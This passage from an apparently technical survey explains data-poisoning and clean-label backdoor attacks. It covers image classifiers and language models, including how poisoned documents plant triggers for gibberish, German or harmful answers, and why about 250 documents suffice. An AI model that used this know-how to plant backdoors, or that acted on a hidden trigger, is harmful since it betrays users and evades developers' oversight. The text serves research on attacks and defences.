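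The exact formulas assume that the model has already found the best direction u. In experiments that trained u by gradient descent together with the other parameters, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. The paper offers the result as a possible reason why the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as its training set grows. The formula explains only part of this, because if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the required trigger strength still grows like n^(1/4). A training set 100 times as large would need a trigger about three times as strong, compared with ten times for the linear model.

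## Experiments with clean-label attacks on neural networks

The exact formulas take an input's features as given, but a deep network learns its own, turning each image into an internal representation that its last layer classifies. A person judges a label by looking at the image, so an attacker can change the representation while the label still looks right.

### Feature collisions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this gap for instance-targeted attacks. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake one photograph of a fish, t, for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image x that minimises

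‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives the network's internal representation and β controls how closely x must resemble the dog. The result still looks like the dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", but its representation nearly coincides with the fish's. A classifier that learns to label this representation "dog" will probably label the fish "dog" as well.

The poisoned image is correctly labelled, but the features that reach the last layer are almost those of a mislabelled copy of the target. Blum and colleagues' one-example attack on the support vector machine placed a correctly labelled point just across the true boundary from the test input. A feature collision creates a similar situation even when the two images are a fish and a dog, which nobody would confuse.

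In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned picture. They repeated this with 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

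Shafahi and colleagues caution that the attack's perfect success rate depends on the last layer having more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801). Such a layer can fit every example, including the poison. As in the worst-case proofs, many hypotheses fit the honest data but disagree about the target's label, and the poison rules out those that label the target correctly. The attacker also knew the network's weights, though not the training data. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), feature collision is reliable when the attacker knows the weights.

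When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, attacks with a single poisoned image failed. The early layers changed during training, which moved the poison's representation back among the other images of its class and left the target's where it was. They then used 50 poisoned images, about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, each made from a different photograph with a faint overlay of the target. About 60% of these attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded. There were only 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between 40% and 80%. The network was also small, with a clean accuracy of 74.5%.

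The poison worked differently in the two experiments. With fixed features, it rotated the last layer's decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. With trainable features, the boundary hardly moved, and the poison instead pulled the target's representation across it. A theory that assumes fixed features can describe only the first effect.

### Hiding the class before adding a trigger

The simplest clean-label backdoor attack pastes the trigger onto images of the target class and changes nothing else. Tsipras and colleagues compared it with a dirty-label attack and with their own method, which makes the class harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes.

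| Attack | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 75 | 0.15% | Very high success |
| Correct labels, images otherwise unchanged | 1,250 | 2.5% | Above 50% success for only one class |
| Correct labels, class disguised by an adversarial disturbance | 75 | 0.15% | Above 50% success for half of the classes |

Tsipras and colleagues checked whether the disguise makes a network rely on the trigger by tracking the loss on disguised images. When the trigger was present, the loss was similar to that on clean images, and often lower, but it stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed. The network was therefore classifying these images correctly only because of the trigger.

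Here, 75 mislabelled images worked better than 1,250 correctly labelled ones. Under label independence, correctly labelled and mislabelled triggers would work equally well, so that assumption fails badly for this comparison. The formulas with informative labels predict a gap, because a correctly labelled example leaves a small residual for the trigger to fit.

Adversarial perturbations worked better than blending images with a generative model, especially when Tsipras and colleagues allowed large changes. They suggest that blended images are blurry and contain little evidence for any class, so a model can classify them with only a weak response to the trigger. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger must outweigh in training, as it must at test time. The effect of random noise fits this account, since a little noise added before the trigger strengthened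 the attack, while a lot ruined it.

The linear example in the previous section gives the same order, because reversing the evidence for an example's own class helps the attacker more than removing it. But removing the evidence still helps the attacker there, so the example doesn't explain why heavy noise would ruin the attack.

The trigger's strength at test time also mattered, as the linear formulas predict. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on faint triggers, then tested them with both faint and fully visible triggers. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost always. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% with data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of images) and at 87% without it. It fell only when they poisoned every image of the target class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified images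 of that class whenever the trigger was absent.

### Choosing hard examples

An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to classify, without disguising their class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attacker who supplies the data for only one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network. This attacker might be a contributor who photographs the plants of one region for a larger collection.

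They used a network someone else had trained to find hard images without seeing the other classes. They measured how far each image's representation was from those of its nearest neighbours in the target class, and poisoned the most isolated images. This distance had a correlation of 0.50 with a standard measure of difficulty that requires training on all the classes.

The table gives attack success on a ResNet-18 when the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class. The poisoned images make up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.38% of GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes.

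| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, hard images | Traffic signs, random images | Traffic signs, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45% | 92% | 6% | 8% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 38% | 61% | 42% | 48% |
| Faint stripes | 61% | 85% | 48% | 56% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. With the striped trigger, it was between 94% and 95% on CIFAR-10 and about 99% on traffic signs, for both random and hard images. The patch may have failed on traffic signs because the signs are easy to recognise, but the poison fraction was also smaller and the images were of a different kind.

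Putting the same kind of patch on randomly chosen, correctly labelled images worked far better for Nguyen and colleagues than it had for Tsipras and colleagues. The choice of network makes a large difference, since this attack succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 78% on a VGG-19, an older design. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked only one CIFAR-10 class, and their definition of success doesn't exclude test images that already belong to that class. If they counted those images, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

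The linear example can show why hard images help. It has a class mean of length 2, 5% poison and a trigger of strength 4, so the poison is a tenth of the target class. Let m be the average position of the poisoned examples along the class difference. With a and b again the weights on the class difference and the trigger, the equations become

5a + 0.2m·b = 2

0.2m·a + 1.8b = 0.2.

A random choice gives m = 2. Choosing the hardest tenth of the class, the examples nearest to the other class, gives m = 0.25, and choosing the easiest tenth gives m = 3.76. The last column of the table shows an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 25 images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, using Narcissus, an earlier attack that optimises the trigger itself.

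| Images poisoned | Weight on the trigger, linear model | Attack success, linear model | Attack success, Narcissus on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | −0.060 | 0.5% | 13% |
| Random | 0.023 | 3.8% | 56% |
| Hardest | 0.100 | 17% | 90% |

The percentages aren't comparable between the two settings, but their order is the same. Hard examples leave a larger residual, so the trigger gets more weight. For the easiest examples the weight is negative, because squared error also penalises scores above 1 and a negative weight lowers them. If labels were independent of features and data were plentiful, all examples would be equally hard, so the attacker couldn't select them by difficulty.

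Knowing the other classes helped the attacker little in these tests. A method that ranks examples by difficulty using the whole training set succeeded 88% of the time with the patch and 81% with the stripes, compared with 92% and 81% for an attacker who saw only one class. With the faint picture, the whole-set method succeeded 58% of the time. The published comparison lists 66% for the one-class attacker, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure for twice as much poison and 53% for the same amount.

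### Physical objects as triggers

A trigger can be an object that someone wears or holds, so nobody has to edit an image at test time. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) photographed ten volunteers with and without accessories such as sunglasses, and cats with objects such as a tennis ball. They wanted a face recognition network to identify one particular person as another whenever the first person wore the accessory.

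In the plain version, the attacker adds correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. When these photographs made up 10% of the target person's images, the attack never worked for four of the five pairs of people. For the fifth pair, it worked 82% of the time, but the sunglasses caused the same confusion 26% of the time without poisoning. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses.

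The stronger attacks leave the sunglasses out of the training images. They make small changes to photographs of the target so that training on them affects the network in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the other person in sunglasses. The labels still look correct to a human. With the larger of two limits on the changes, the best of these attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for all five pairs. With the smaller limit, success ranged from 0% to 98%.

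The tennis ball was much less effective than the sunglasses. Under the larger limit and with the same share of poison, it caused the network to mistake cats for another animal between 10% and 36% of the time, depending on the animal. Dao and colleagues point out that sunglasses cover the eyes, which the network needs to recognise a face, while a tennis ball leaves most of the cat visible. In the linear model, a trigger that hides natural features both adds its own score and lowers the score it has to overcome. Clean accuracy was above 99% for faces and above 93% for animals.

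Success also varied with the object and the pair of people. For one pair, a sticker never worked as a trigger and a face mask worked 94% of the time. For another pair, the sticker worked 65% of the time and the mask 59%. In a separate test, a better method for computing the changes raised success from 52% to 98% with the other settings unchanged. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every trigger and method of this kind, including untried ones.

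The backdoors also responded to people and objects the attacker hadn't intended. When the trigger was a fake beard, the model mistook other people wearing it for the target 12.5% of the time, and the intended person activated the backdoor with similar objects 51% of the time. An extra term in the attack's objective reduced the first figure to 3.9% but barely affected the second. The formulas in the earlier sections measure the response to one exact trigger, so they don't cover these errors.

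### What counts as a correct label in text

A language model learns to predict the next token from the text before it. Every position in a document is therefore a training example, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the label. No annotator assigns these labels, so "correctly labelled" can mean several things:

| Standard for a correct label | Gibberish after a trigger | Sudden switch from English to German | Harmful answer to a harmful question |
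|---|---|---|---|
| Any text that someone wrote | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Text that an ordinary author might have written | Rarely correct | Sometimes correct | Often correct |
| The reply that a developer wants from an assistant | Wrong | Wrong unless the user asks for German | Wrong |

Under the loosest standard, a ban on wrong labels excludes nothing. This was also true under label independence, but only because inputs there carried no information about labels. In ordinary text, the preceding words carry a great deal of information about the next one. Requiring text that an ordinary author might write resembles the rule that accepts any label honest sampling might have produced. This standard is hard to enforce one document at a time, because a single document with a strange phrase may not be part of an attack, even when hundreds with the same phrase are.

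In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch to German, because both behaviors are abnormal at every stage of training. A backdoor that makes a model respond to harmful requests with harmful text would be invisible during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, because a model without safety training is expected to continue such requests that way anyway.

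Their attacker could change the poisoned examples freely. In fine-tuning, the later stage where a developer trains the model on example replies, the poisoned examples paired harmful questions with harmful answers, while the clean ones taught the model to refuse. This is a dirty-label attack by the developer's standard. A clean-label version would add a trigger to questions and keep the replies a careful annotator would write. If the question already makes the reply predictable, the models with informative labels suggest that the trigger would gain little weight, as with the plain trigger on a bird.

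### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

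The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of generated text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of 50 indicated noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though the poison fraction fell by a factor of about 22. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model during training.

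In further experiments, Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added documents that switch to German after a trigger. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large share of each batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. They therefore suspect that the number of updates containing poison also matters.

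Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success for a given number of poisoned examples. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. However, the added clean data were harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues always included as many harmful questions answered with refusals as poisoned examples, so they didn't test whether many more refusals would weaken the backdoor.

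These results don't refute theories that use ε, but they do affect what such theories should hold constant. For ridge regression with one trigger feature, let t be the number of poisoned examples and s the variance of that feature in the clean data, independent of the labels. The output on the trigger is then

tα² / (tα² + n(s + λ)).

If s and λ are fixed and positive, the output falls as n grows, and keeping it constant requires more poison or a stronger trigger. If the feature never appears in the clean data, s is zero. If the total penalty nλ also stays fixed, the output depends only on t, which agrees with the one-poison theorem. These experiments may be closer to the second case, because an unusual string hardly ever appears in ordinary text. But a language model isn't a ridge regression, and the formula doesn't explain why the number should be near 250.

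In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples that suffices also doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the VC dimension and so, usually, with the number of weights. In the experiments, the number needed stayed about the same while the number of weights grew by a factor of 22. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient number, so fewer may work. Error bounds with a factor of 1/ε are useless here because that factor is about 600,000 for the largest model.

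For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the worst-case theorems are more encouraging. Blum and colleagues' voting learner becomes safer as the amount of honest data grows. To defend against 250 poisoned documents, it would need 2,501 models, each trained on its own separate data and with enough of it to be accurate. Ordinary language model training produces one model from all the data, so the theorem's protection doesn't apply.

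The failure with 100 documents doesn't establish a safe level, because differently written documents might succeed. The experiments also don't show how common backdoors are in deployed models, since the researchers added all the poisoned documents themselves. Some poisoned text can pass the filters developers use to clean training data.

A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. In their smaller tests of later fine-tuning, the pretraining backdoors did not survive. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors added after pretraining could persist through safety training, particularly in larger models. Survival therefore depends partly on the order of the training data, which ε and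 the number of poisoned documents don't measure.
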